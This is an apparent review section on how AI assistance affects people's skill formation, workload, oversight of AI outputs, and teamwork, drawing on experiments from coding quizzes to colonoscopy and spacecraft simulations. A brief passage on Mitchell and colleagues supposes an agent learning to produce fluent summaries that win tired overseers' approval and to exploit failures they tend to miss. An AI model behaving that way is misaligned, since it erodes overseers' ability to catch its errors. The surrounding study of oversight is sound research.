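In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 mostly junior software engineers complete two tasks with a programming library that was new to them. Those with an AI assistant then averaged 50% on a quiz, compared with 67% for those who coded by hand, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The group with the assistant was not significantly faster.

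How the engineers used the AI also seemed to affect their scores. InfoQ (2026) reports that those who asked it conceptual questions scored 65% or higher, close to the average for coding by hand, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. Again, the engineers chose their own approach, so those who understood least may have been the quickest to delegate.

Not every experiment finds a loss. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review, describes one by Contractor and Reyes in which 211 people took a supervised test. Access to an assistant beforehand raised unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had the assistant.

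### Studies that measured both effort and learning

A common explanation for these losses is that people who use AI make less effort, but several of the studies infer this without measuring mental effort. Liu and colleagues counted skipped problems, Wu and colleagues used the share of time before a request for help, and Rismanchian and colleagues used the total time on a problem. Time is a weak substitute because a student who thinks hard for one minute can make more effort than one who stares at the screen for five.

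A few recent experiments measured both effort and later unaided performance, with conflicting results. White, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, found that AI increased effort. They had 20 computer science students read six pieces of code, three of them with a chatbot available, while responding to a buzzer, as in the drone experiment by Boehm and colleagues. Students responded to the buzzer 11% more slowly when they had the chatbot, but their NASA-TLX ratings did not change. They then answered questions about the code without AI, and the extra effort did not improve their answers.

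The added effort may have been wasted on writing prompts and comparing the chatbot's explanation with the code. But the quiz was a weak test of learning, because most students scored close to the maximum and the code stayed on the screen while they answered.

Bergh and Vassar found the reverse, that less effort went with less learning. They analysed data from 55 students who completed three increasingly difficult programming tasks with either ChatGPT or an ordinary web search. Both groups rated the first task as equally effortful, but on the later tasks, ratings rose by over a point more (on a nine-point scale) in the web search group. The ChatGPT group wrote better code (89% compared with 69%) but answered fewer questions about the tasks correctly afterwards (41% compared with 53%). The gap in correct answers was about the same two days later.

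Cognitive offloading would predict this result, although effort may not be the whole reason. The ChatGPT group finished in 16 minutes on average, compared with 24 for the other group, so its students also had less time to commit anything to memory. Some questions were about details of the students' own code, which people remember better if they wrote it themselves. The study is therefore better evidence about memory for the work than about the ability to program. Heart and pupil measurements showed no clear difference in workload, but the researchers had to discard most of the heart data.

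Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) found in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* that AI help made little difference to effort or performance once it was gone. In one experiment, 111 people played the end of an Othello game with an AI coach and then played two more endings alone, while another 100 played all three alone. The coached group did better with the coach but not significantly better afterwards. On NASA-TLX, the two groups rated the unaided games as similarly demanding and differed only in that the coached group felt more successful.

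Individual players varied far more than the averages suggest. Li and colleagues picked out two players as extreme cases. One asked the coach for every move, mostly by typing "now?", and rated the effort at 1 out of 7. This player narrowly won with the coach and then lost badly alone. The other asked about general principles, rated the effort at 4 and lost badly with the coach, but then tied for the best unaided score in the study. Across the whole group, players who explained their reasoning to the coach more often did better alone and those who asked for moves more often did worse, but these are also correlations.

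Maier and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments, in which 704 people practised fractions and then took an unaided test. Some had no AI, and some had an assistant that gave complete answers only on request. Others had the same assistant plus feedback on how much of the work they were handing to it, a points system that rewarded using less help, or both. Participants rated their mental effort during practice from 1 to 9.

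| Group | Effort in practice | Correct in practice | Correct in unaided test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 7.63 | 68% | 65% |
| AI only | 7.55 | 77% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 7.24 | 79% | 67% |
| AI with points | 7.84 | 74% | 58% |
| AI with both | 7.51 | 78% | 64% |

AI access alone did not significantly reduce test scores, perhaps because fewer than 40% of that group ever asked for a complete answer. But the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a loss like the one in Liu and colleagues' second experiment.

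More surprisingly, the group with feedback reported the least effort and had the highest test score, while the group with points reported the most effort and had the lowest score. The differences in effort are small, and they may be a result of learning rather than a cause, because people who understand how to divide fractions find the next problem easier. The points may also have discouraged people from asking for explanations they needed, leaving them to struggle with problems they did not understand.

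In this experiment, the assistant with feedback had the lowest effort rating, and its users did best on the unaided test. In Bergh and Vassar's experiment, ChatGPT had the lowest rating, but its users remembered less. A designer therefore can't rely on the lowest rating to choose the assistant that best helps people learn. Choosing the highest rating would be no better, because the designer would pick web search in Bergh and Vassar's experiment but the points system in this one.

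## How workload affects the quality of human oversight

What people learn from working with an AI affects how well they can oversee it, because someone who cannot do a task will often fail to notice that an AI has done it badly. But skilled people also miss errors if they have no capacity left to look for them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) divides oversight into monitoring and intervention, and treats monitoring as a signal detection task, in which the overseer must pick out a few faulty outputs among many sound ones. High workload can harm both monitoring and intervention. A dispatcher may overlook a wrong diagnosis, or may notice it and leave it because correcting it would take twenty minutes.

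### How busy people miss errors

When workload is high, attention narrows to whatever seems most urgent. Conklin, Gao and North (2026) call this attentional tunnelling in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, a paper on cyber defence aboard submarines, and point out that it gives no outward sign. A dispatcher busy restoring power to a hospital may never see a warning from a second substation, and so will not hesitate over it or mention it afterwards.

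Busy people also spend less time on each check. According to *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), hard tasks and tight deadlines push people towards shallow thinking and quick decisions even without AI. Using a chatbot adds to the workload, so users may take shortcuts regardless of how much they trust it. A warning that the AI makes mistakes would probably not help much, because users lack the capacity to act on it.

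Difficulty also makes people depend more on the machine when they are least able to tell whether it is right. In experiments described in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, people classified shapes with an automated aid. When the shapes were hard to classify, people asked for help more often and the aid influenced them more. An unreliable aid could make their performance worse.

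People learn to disregard alarms when false ones are frequent. Conklin and colleagues cite a 2023 report by the security company Vectra AI, in which security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, could not deal with 67% of them, and said that 83% were false. If the teams chose at random which alerts to handle, they would leave about 500 real ones unexamined every day. Vectra AI sells software for detecting attacks, so it has an interest in reporting large numbers, but hospitals have the same problem. Conklin and colleagues also cite studies in which 85% to 99.4% of alarms in clinical settings were invalid, and intensive care units had up to 350 alarms per bed per day.

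Ignoring a type of alarm that has been false a hundred times is reasonable, and it frees capacity for other work. But a person who does this will probably also ignore the next alarm of that type, even if it is real.

AI agents create a similar problem when they keep asking for permission. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 incident reports and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had switched on automatic approval. Some people do this because they would otherwise face hundreds of prompts per session, so adding more prompts can reduce oversight. In 31 reports, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run a short setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

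### Complacency

Complacency means checking an automated system less than its error rate warrants. People easily form this habit when the system is usually right, because almost every check finds no error and the time could be better spent on other tasks.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, first demonstrated the effect of complacency on performance. They had 40 people use a flight simulator on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated system monitored for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. For some participants, the system detected a constant proportion of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the proportion switched between low and high every ten minutes.

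After about 20 minutes of monitoring automation alongside other tasks, participants were substantially worse at catching its failures if its reliability was constant than if it varied. When monitoring was the only task, people caught failures very efficiently whether or not the reliability varied, so the failures were not hard to see. Participants with other tasks probably missed them because they were looking elsewhere. When reliability varied, the regular periods of poor performance may have reminded participants to keep checking.

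This experiment compared constant reliability with varying reliability, so it does not by itself show that better automation makes people more complacent. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* makes that broader claim, arguing that operators of systems that fail once in ten million hours tend to underestimate the chance of an error because most of them have never seen one.

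Recent tests with AI agents suggest that people can miss errors even when they check. In *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 participants oversaw an agent's work. They ran tests and inspected the outputs, but did not produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect, and sometimes misread the evidence they had. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although the proportion of defects they found varied a lot. Operators' confidence would therefore be a poor guide to which outputs need a second look.

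Better displays may not make human oversight more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three user studies of how people check an agent's work. Participants who saw a detailed list of the agent's steps missed small but important errors. The researchers then built a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate, so a company that measured only speed and confidence would have judged the display a success.

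### Attention during quiet monitoring

People gradually lose attention even when monitoring is their only task. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement, which *Quantitative description of cognitive fatigue in repetitive monotonous tasks* (2026) defines as the changing probability of a critical error as time on the task increases. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* traces the research back to Mackworth and cites several studies in which people could not sustain efficient attention for hours. The participants who monitored well in the complacency experiments worked in 30-minute sessions, and might have done worse over a whole shift.

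The most common explanation is resource theory, which holds that continuous concentration gradually uses up a person's capacity for attention. If so, the remedy would be rest. Another possibility is that people's minds wander because the task does little to hold their attention, as when they supervise a partly automated car. In that case, they may need more to do.

In *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, researchers at the French aerospace laboratory ONERA tested whether complacency causes such wandering. They had 16 colleagues supervise automation of varying reliability, and expected minds to wander more when it was more reliable. Reliability made no clear difference, but participants were less engaged in the task when their minds wandered. A sample of 16 is too small to rule out a modest effect, but the result suggests that making an AI less predictable would not necessarily keep its overseers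 attentive.

A moderate loss of attention can greatly increase the number of missed errors. If a reviewer catches 90% of errors in the first hour and 60% in the fourth, the catch rate has fallen by a third, but the share of errors missed has quadrupled, from 10% to 40%.

### How much one reviewer can check

Even a reviewer who never tires can check only a limited number of outputs. Suppose an AI produces 200 outputs a day, of which 10 are faulty, and one reviewer has 8 hours to check them. A careful check takes 6 minutes, so the reviewer can do 80 a day. Checking all 200 leaves 2.4 minutes for each. The catch rates in this table are invented.

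| Method | Outputs checked | Faults among them | Share caught | Faults found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful checks of a random sample | 80 | 4 on average | 90% | 3.6 |
| Quick checks of everything | 200 | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| Careful checks of the riskiest outputs | 80 | 8 | 90% | 7.2 |

Careful checks of a random sample find the fewest faults because the reviewer never sees six of the ten. Quick checks of every output find more, as long as they catch more than 36% of faults. Careful checks of the 80 riskiest outputs find the most, but only if the risk ranking is good. If those 80 contained five faults instead of eight, careful checks would find 4.5, fewer than quick checks of everything.

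The example also assumes that the reviewer works for eight hours without a break and is as alert for the 80th check as for the first. If the catch rate fell to 60% for the last 20 checks and the eight faults were spread evenly through the day, the reviewer would find 6.6 of them. Checking the riskiest outputs first would reduce this loss.

AI systems with similar accuracy can need very different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 points. People had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's to reach the same 76% reliability. With 200 outputs a day and 6 minutes per check, that difference would add nearly two hours to the reviewer's day. Many organisations have to make time for review, since 74% of the 86 deployed systems in another study the paper cites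 relied mainly on human evaluation.

### Matching review to the operator's capacity

A risk ranking is based only on the outputs, and Conklin and colleagues propose also considering how busy the reviewer is. Their example is a submarine's Fire Control Technician, a sailor on duty who tracks nearby vessels and helps plan the use of the submarine's weapons. In their proposal, this sailor also watches a display of security alerts from a network of nearly a thousand devices. A few alerts may report an attack, but others concern outdated printer software or faults that the crew cannot fix at sea, so the sailor learns to ignore the display. Workload is highest in situations such as moving through a crowded passage near the surface, when a real intrusion would also do the most damage.

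Because body sensors would be impractical on a submarine, Conklin and colleagues would estimate workload from telemetry, the data the submarine already records about itself. Workload counts as high if there is a torpedo in the water, or if the submarine is at periscope depth, is tracking more than 15 contacts, or has manoeuvred three or more times in the past hour. Deep water and training exercises count as low. The system separately estimates exposure to attack, which rises when communications links are active. During a routine communications session, workload is low and exposure is high, so the system shows the sailor more alerts. If the submarine is evading a torpedo with its links closed, the system holds back less important alerts.

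For each alert, the system chooses one of four levels of review. It can handle and log the alert automatically, prompt the sailor to check the riskiest step in the AI's reasoning, prompt the sailor to do a full check, or send the alert to specialists on shore if the submarine can communicate. As workload rises, the system shows the sailor fewer alerts, and in less detail.

The proposal is untested. Conklin and colleagues call its central claim, that telemetry predicts how well people review, "a falsifiable hypothesis rather than a result", and say that their thresholds need calibrating. The rules also give a novice and a veteran the same estimate. An attacker might also manipulate the estimate. Conklin and colleagues leave out the number of non-security alerts partly for this reason, but they count security alerts, which an attacker could presumably inflate to make the sailor look too busy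 to review.

They worry that hiding alerts from a busy operator "can train the operator to rubber-stamp". An operator used to the AI handling most alerts may approve the rest without much thought, especially when multitasking, which encourages complacency. They therefore require the system to log every alert it handles alone and to make the operator review some of them at regular intervals.

Such sampling finds faults slowly. In the example of 200 outputs, the 120 that the ranking leaves unchecked contain two faults. Carefully checking ten of those a day, chosen at random, would find a fault about once every seven working days. But without these checks, nobody would learn that the ranking was missing any faults.

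### Does overseeing AI make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the problem is deeper than a shortage of time. They write that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that the design of current AI agents wears down the abilities people need to oversee them.

One argument is that agents overload the people who oversee them. A person using an agent has to pursue their own goal while also approving actions, judging whether each step is safe and anticipating its consequences. The agent produces plans, reasoning and tool calls faster than anyone can read them. People cope with this volume by relying on shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests, and they stop paying close attention to what they approve.

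Over the longer term, Bainbridge's irony applies to agents. As people hand more work to agents, they become less able to judge it or take over. Novices may never acquire the skill.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop through training. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems using people's approval. A tired overseer may approve a plan because its summary is fluent and confident. If the developer treats this approval as a sign of success, the system may learn to write more such summaries, which makes careful checking even less likely. An agent might also learn which failures its overseers tend to miss. Mitchell and colleagues do not measure this loop, and its strength would depend on how much a developer relies on users' approval.

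Mitchell and colleagues answer several objections. One is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. This makes adaptation harder but does not rule it out. Another objection is that better explanations and records will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these would help, but point out that reading them takes the same attention that oversight has already depleted.

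They recommend remedies that do not depend on the overseer's judgement at the time, including taking breaks, rotating between tasks, and planting known errors to see whether the overseer catches them. Planted errors could be used to measure the catch rates that were invented for the review example, but a reviewer would have to see dozens of them before the estimate was precise. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to judge performance.

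The argument combines a temporary decline in oversight with a lasting loss of skill, and the two need different evidence. Experiments on complacency and vigilance support the temporary decline well, in which an overseer who approves carelessly after three hours may be fine the next morning. A lasting loss of skill is a stronger claim, and its best-known test in experienced professionals comes from medicine.

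### The endoscopists who found fewer growths

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that in late 2021 introduced an AI for spotting adenomas. The same doctors then worked with the AI on some days and without it on others. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged about 28 years' experience.

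Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The plausible range for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the drop remained after they adjusted for patients' age and sex. They suggest that doctors came to rely on the AI and were less motivated and focused without it. In an earlier experiment they cite, people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was helping, which is consistent with waiting for the AI to mark something.

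But the researchers could not assign clinics at random to start using AI, and the clinics' workload also changed. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI, mainly because Poland had suspended its bowel cancer screening programme, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), notes that a fuller schedule could have left doctors with less time or made them more tired. The fall in detection may therefore be partly an effect of workload. The study had no records of how long doctors spent inspecting each bowel, which could have helped to settle this.

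The patients may also have differed in ways that the adjustment missed, since the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation as a possible explanation. The detection rate with AI in the second period was 25.3%, lower than the doctors had achieved before they had AI, although this difference was not statistically significant. Either relying on the AI had weakened the doctors' detection by more than the AI improved it, or something unrelated had lowered detection both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues favour the first explanation, and suggest that trials may have overstated the benefits of such AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided performance it had already weakened.

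Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Osmani doubts that people with decades of experience could lose their skill within three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead. In a letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest "skill reallocation", in which doctors pay less attention to spotting growths because the AI does it, and more to tasks such as bringing the whole bowel lining into view. A patient examined on a day without AI could still be worse off. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues say that they designed the study to generate hypotheses.

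Two other studies found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The researchers counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a less established measure than adenoma detection.

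| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found that neither group was significantly better or worse after they stopped using AI than before they started. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a small loss of skill, but not one as large as the Polish estimate. The less experienced doctors gained more than a year of practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden a loss.

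Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested doctors after removing the AI, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. The Polish effect might therefore be temporary, which would fit a change of habit better than a loss of skill. But this does not explain the results in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), where AI remained in use throughout the study in half of the hospital's examination rooms. Over three years and 4,712 colonoscopies, detection without AI did not decline, and it improved among doctors who were already good at finding adenomas. Three years of ordinary practice could again have masked a loss, and *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, notes that the research team included developers of the AI.

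The colonoscopy evidence therefore only weakly supports Mitchell and colleagues' claim of a lasting loss. Their concern about oversight does not depend entirely on that claim, because a doctor who has merely stopped looking carefully will also miss what the AI misses. Hospitals could detect either problem by recording performance with and without AI separately, as van de Sande and colleagues recommend. A combined figure could stay level while unaided detection fell.

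## What teams learn when one member is an AI

A team that works with an AI has to learn when to believe it, which member knows what, and how to coordinate. Learning this takes attention, so a team that is always busy could use an AI for months and still use it badly. Separate records of performance with and without the AI would help doctors, who otherwise have to judge from experience how good the AI is.

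### Learning when the AI is right

People learn how reliable an AI is by comparing its answers with the correct ones. In *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024) analysed this process in 240 students who had classified vessels on a map. For each vessel, a student chose one of six types, saw an automated system's recommendation and decided whether to accept it. The student then saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the system was to be right next time. The system's reliability could change without warning. For some students, it switched between 95% and 55% every 40 vessels.

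The students' estimates followed the true reliability, but with a delay, and the system's latest answer affected them strongly. Strickland and colleagues compared several models of this learning. Their starting point was the delta rule, in which a person corrects an estimate by a fixed fraction of the latest error:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the system was right and 0 if it was wrong. The model that fitted best in seven of the eight groups assumes that a person keeps two such estimates, one that changes slowly and one that changes fast. The person normally uses the slow one, but switches to the fast one when the gap between them exceeds a threshold, because a large gap suggests that the system has changed. In one group, the average learning rates were 0.03 and 0.35, and the threshold was 31 percentage points. With those values,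 someone who starts with both estimates at 80% would respond like this:

| System's answer | Slow estimate | Fast estimate | Gap | Estimate used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 80% | 80% | 0 | 80% |
| Wrong | 78% | 52% | 26 | 78% |
| Wrong | 75% | 34% | 41 | 34% |
| Right | 76% | 57% | 19 | 76% |

In the model, one error barely lowers the person's confidence in the system, a second in a row more than halves it, and one correct answer restores most of it. This reaction is sensible if the system may have broken down, but a system that is right 80% of the time will also make two errors in a row by chance, once or twice in every 40 answers. The model also doesn't fit everyone. Among students whose estimates clearly favoured one model, between 7% and 47%, depending on the group, were best described by a model in which they learned nothing.

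These students had only one task, and they saw the correct answer every time. Strickland and colleagues suggest that busy operators might stop updating their estimates and fall back on earlier ones, but they did not test this. *Teammates Instead of Tools* cites research in which operators neglected to monitor agents during peaks of unrelated work, and this neglect could keep them from updating their estimates.

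A high workload could slow learning if it leads the operator to check fewer of the AI's answers. At a learning rate of 0.03, the slow estimate takes about 23 outcomes to move halfway to the true reliability. An operator who finds out the correct answer only one time in four would need about 90 answers from the AI to get that far.

The damage is worse if the operator overlooks errors in particular, as people did in the complacency experiments when they had other tasks. Suppose an AI gets 80 of 100 diagnoses right and a dispatcher notices only half of the 20 wrong ones. The AI will appear 90% reliable to the dispatcher, and further experience will make the dispatcher more confident in that wrong figure.

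A high workload might also help an operator learn how well the AI performs, because a busy operator hands it more work, provided that someone later reports which answers were wrong.

### Do people and AI really do worse together?

The lack of such reports matters for a well-known finding. Vaccaro and colleagues combined 74 studies and found that, on average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two alone. This seems to suggest that an organisation should use the better one and leave the other out.

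Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy*, reanalysed the same 74 studies and found that few gave people much chance to learn. The typical study had one session, no practice trials, 30 main trials and no feedback about the correct answers. Only ten of the 74 gave such feedback to any participants, and only three of those ten looked at how people's use of the AI changed from trial to trial. Another review they cite found feedback in just six of 124 studies. Even with feedback, at the slow learning rate in the vessel task, about 40% of the error in a person's first impression would remain after 30 trials.

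Berger and colleagues then compared results with and without feedback. The table gives the difference, in standard deviations, between the combination and the better of the two alone. A negative number means the combination did worse.

| Conditions | Results analysed | Difference | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
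| AI explanations, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| AI explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

The difference between results with and without feedback was largest when the AI explained its answers, and there was no clear difference when it didn't. Explanations were associated with clearly worse results when people never found out whether the AI was right, and possibly with better results when they did. Berger and colleagues think people need feedback to learn when to believe an explanation.

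This weakens the claim that people and AI underperform together, but it does not establish the opposite. Both estimates with feedback are compatible with no benefit, and the more encouraging one rests on only 24 results. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so those that provided it may have differed in other ways, although the pattern held when Berger and colleagues checked the study characteristics that Vaccaro and colleagues had considered. The benefit of feedback could also be larger than it looks, because most studies reported only an average over all trials, including the early ones before people had learned anything.

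The original finding is best read as applying to people who use an unfamiliar AI briefly and rarely learn when it is wrong. Many jobs are like that. For example, a dispatcher who accepts a mistaken diagnosis may never find out if the repair crew fixes the real fault without reporting the mistake. Feedback and explanations both take attention, so an overloaded operator might gain little from either, though the reanalysis does not test this.

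### Learning who knows what

In a team of people, nobody has to know everything. One dispatcher knows the old substations, another knows the new software, and the rest remember whom to ask. Psychologists call this arrangement a transactive memory system. It saves effort once it exists, but people have to talk to build it. *The GenAI Who Knew Too Little* (Meske, Hermanns and Brachten, 2026) cites research on virtual teams in which talk about the task helped members recognise each other's expertise, while the amount of talk mattered less later on. A team too busy to talk in its first weeks might therefore miss out on that benefit for much longer, though the research did not vary workload.

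Meske and colleagues interviewed 14 people who regularly used generative AI at work, 11 of them daily or almost daily. The interviewees had a fair idea of the AI's strengths. They were happy for it to polish text whose content they had already checked, but they did not trust it with facts that were new to them. The AI had no comparable information about what they knew. It could pick up their background during a conversation, but one interviewee said, "As soon as I go to a different chat, it's lost again."

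The person therefore has to keep track of both what they know and what the AI knows. A colleague who knows that a dispatcher has twenty years' experience can skip the basics, but the dispatcher has to tell the AI about that experience again the next day. Interviewees also checked the AI's answers in a way they did not check a trusted supervisor's. Human teams work out who knows what mostly at the start, while a person working with an AI has to do part of this again in each new chat. An AI that remembered its users would remove some of this work, but users would then need to know what it remembered and whether that was still true.

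The interviews did not measure workload or follow anyone over time, and they covered individuals who each use an AI, so they provide little evidence about teams in which several people share one. Meske and colleagues do cite research by Fügener and colleagues, which found that AI advice made individuals more accurate but reduced the knowledge unique to each of them, so that small groups benefited while larger ones could do worse. If every dispatcher asks the same AI about the old substations, eventually no one on the team may be able to answer those questions without it.

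### Learning to coordinate

Coordination takes effort at first because team members have to watch each other and work out what the others will do next. With practice, they get better at predicting each other's actions and need to watch less. A heavy workload could interrupt this learning by keeping members absorbed in their own jobs. A task that is too easy may not teach coordination either, since members can succeed without adjusting to one another.

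In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (Qin, Lee and Sajda, 2025), teams of three flew a simulated spacecraft through a series of rings in virtual reality, which required constant adjustment. One member steered left and right, another steered up and down, and the third controlled the speed, each with a different view. Ten teams consisted of three people new to the task. In another 12, two newcomers flew with "Alice", whom the researchers introduced as an advanced AI. Alice was really an experimenter who knew the task well and spoke through a voice changer.

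The teams with Alice passed significantly fewer rings than the all-human teams, despite having an expert at the controls. The two kinds of team did about equally well with the largest, easiest rings, but the all-human teams did significantly better with medium and small ones.

Each team came for three sessions, at least a day apart. The all-human teams' lead was statistically significant only in the second and third sessions. Qin and colleagues take this to mean that human teams benefit more from experience. They may be right, but neither kind of team improved significantly over the three sessions, and a gap can become statistically significant without growing much.

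Participants initially rated Alice as less helpful and a weaker leader than all-human teams rated the person in the same role, but by the third session the ratings were similar. Their trust in Alice also rose with each session, so they would have told a manager that the teamwork was improving, even though their teams continued to do worse.

People who flew with Alice had wider pupils, blinked more, pressed their controls more often and talked less than people in all-human teams. Pupils widened as the rings got smaller in the all-human teams, but not in the teams with Alice. Qin and colleagues suggest that people flying with Alice were overstimulated or had disengaged, and they read the extra blinking as either lower engagement or higher load. Because these states are nearly opposite and the researchers did not ask participants how hard they were working, the measurements don't establish whether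 Alice increased their workload.

The AI label also may not have caused the poor performance. The researchers ran the two kinds of team in separate phases and did not randomly assign people to them. They had to exclude 13 of the 23 all-human teams, mostly because of technical problems, but only one of the 13 teams with Alice. An expert who sets the speed may be hard for two beginners to follow, whatever they believe about who is flying. A fairer test would give every team the same expert and tell only half of them that the expert was an AI.

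In *Teaming with AI*, Qin and Sajda trained a model to predict a team member's next control action from the other members' recent behaviour and bodily signals. All-human teams whose actions were easier to predict also performed better. This is only a correlation, but it fits the idea that members of a well-coordinated team know what to expect of each other.

A teammate presented as a machine does not always do such harm. In *When robots reshape teams*, Spenceley and Mehta (2026) had 21 pairs of people search a simulated building for victims, sometimes with a human navigator and sometimes with a robot that an experimenter secretly controlled. Both navigators gave the same directions. Neither the number of victims found (4.7 on average with the human and 4.2 with the robot) nor the pairs' ratings of mental effort differed significantly. But the pairs stood still to discuss what to do next for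 about six seconds per search with the robot, compared with one second with the human. The person in command also trusted the robot less.

This comparison is stronger than the spacecraft one because every pair worked with both navigators. The navigator also spoke only when someone asked for a suggestion, so the team could pause to think. Three people steering one spacecraft can't do that. How tightly the members depend on each other may therefore matter more than whether they believe one of them is a machine. The extra pauses are a minor drawback, but a workload questionnaire did not detect them.

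In both experiments a person controlled the "AI", so the results show how people treat a supposed machine but not how well real machines coordinate. *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, a review, describes an experiment with a real software teammate in a simulated drone mission. Teams with the software did as well as teams of human novices but volunteered less information. Members of good teams tend to share information before anyone asks, which shows that they have learned what the others need. When a teammate does not do this, someone else has to remember to ask, perhaps when they are busiest.

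### Learning from each other in student teams

People on a team also learn from hearing each other's ideas. *Coordinating Minds*, a randomised trial presented in April 2026, assigned undergraduates to teams with or without an AI collaborator and had them solve a problem in an online chat. Students in human-only teams reported significantly more mutual learning and said their teams considered members' ideas more inclusively. Teams with an AI agreed more on their final solution.

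Random assignment makes it likely that the AI caused these differences, but the learning outcomes are students' perceptions, and the trial's summary reports no test of what they learned. People can feel they learned a lot from a lively argument and remember little of it. The greater agreement is also ambiguous, because a team can agree after weighing every option or simply not object to the AI's first suggestion.

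Choi, Samadi and colleagues (2025), in *Read the Room or Lead the Room*, studied what students and AI teammates wrote while working together. The 179 students worked in teams of either three people or two people and a GPT-4 agent. They ranked 15 items, such as matches and a compass, by how useful they would be for survival after a crash landing. The AI's messages were about three times as long as the students' and often repeated earlier points. The AI tended to lead the planning, while students who worked with it used more social language than those in all-human teams.

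Students could learn less when an AI teammate writes long, repetitive messages, because reading them wastes effort. They could also learn less when the AI does the planning, because they get less useful practice at it. Choi and colleagues measured neither workload nor learning, so this is a guess based on the research on individuals.

A single session can also be misleading. Nixon, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Out of sync*, followed 17 student teams who worked with an AI teammate for about ten minutes a week over five weeks. The AI challenged quick agreement in some teams and invited quiet members to speak in others. Students always rated the inviting AI as less helpful. Its teams also rated their collaboration lower than the other teams did at first, but higher by the end.

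This could mean that teams need several weeks to benefit from an AI that draws people out, but the researchers also loosened the limits on what both AIs could say after the first session, and the inviting AI may have gained more from that change. The collaboration score averaged only three survey questions, and the study had no teams without an AI for comparison. Even so, a school choosing between the two AIs after one session would probably have picked the one whose teams ended up less satisfied with their collaboration.

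### The missing evidence on workload

Nixon and colleagues did not measure workload, and the studies that do seldom follow a team long enough to show what it learns. Nixon and colleagues cite a review by Prieto and colleagues of 62 studies on learning with AI, most of which lasted a single session.

*Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026) is one of the closest attempts to measure both workload and learning. In the study, 38 people played four 80-second rounds of a cooking game with an AI partner and filled in NASA-TLX, a workload questionnaire, after each round. For some, the AI announced what it was about to do, either in text or aloud. Game scores rose by 11 points per round with spoken announcements, 8 with text and 5 with none. Neither these differences nor the differences in workload between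 the groups were statistically significant.

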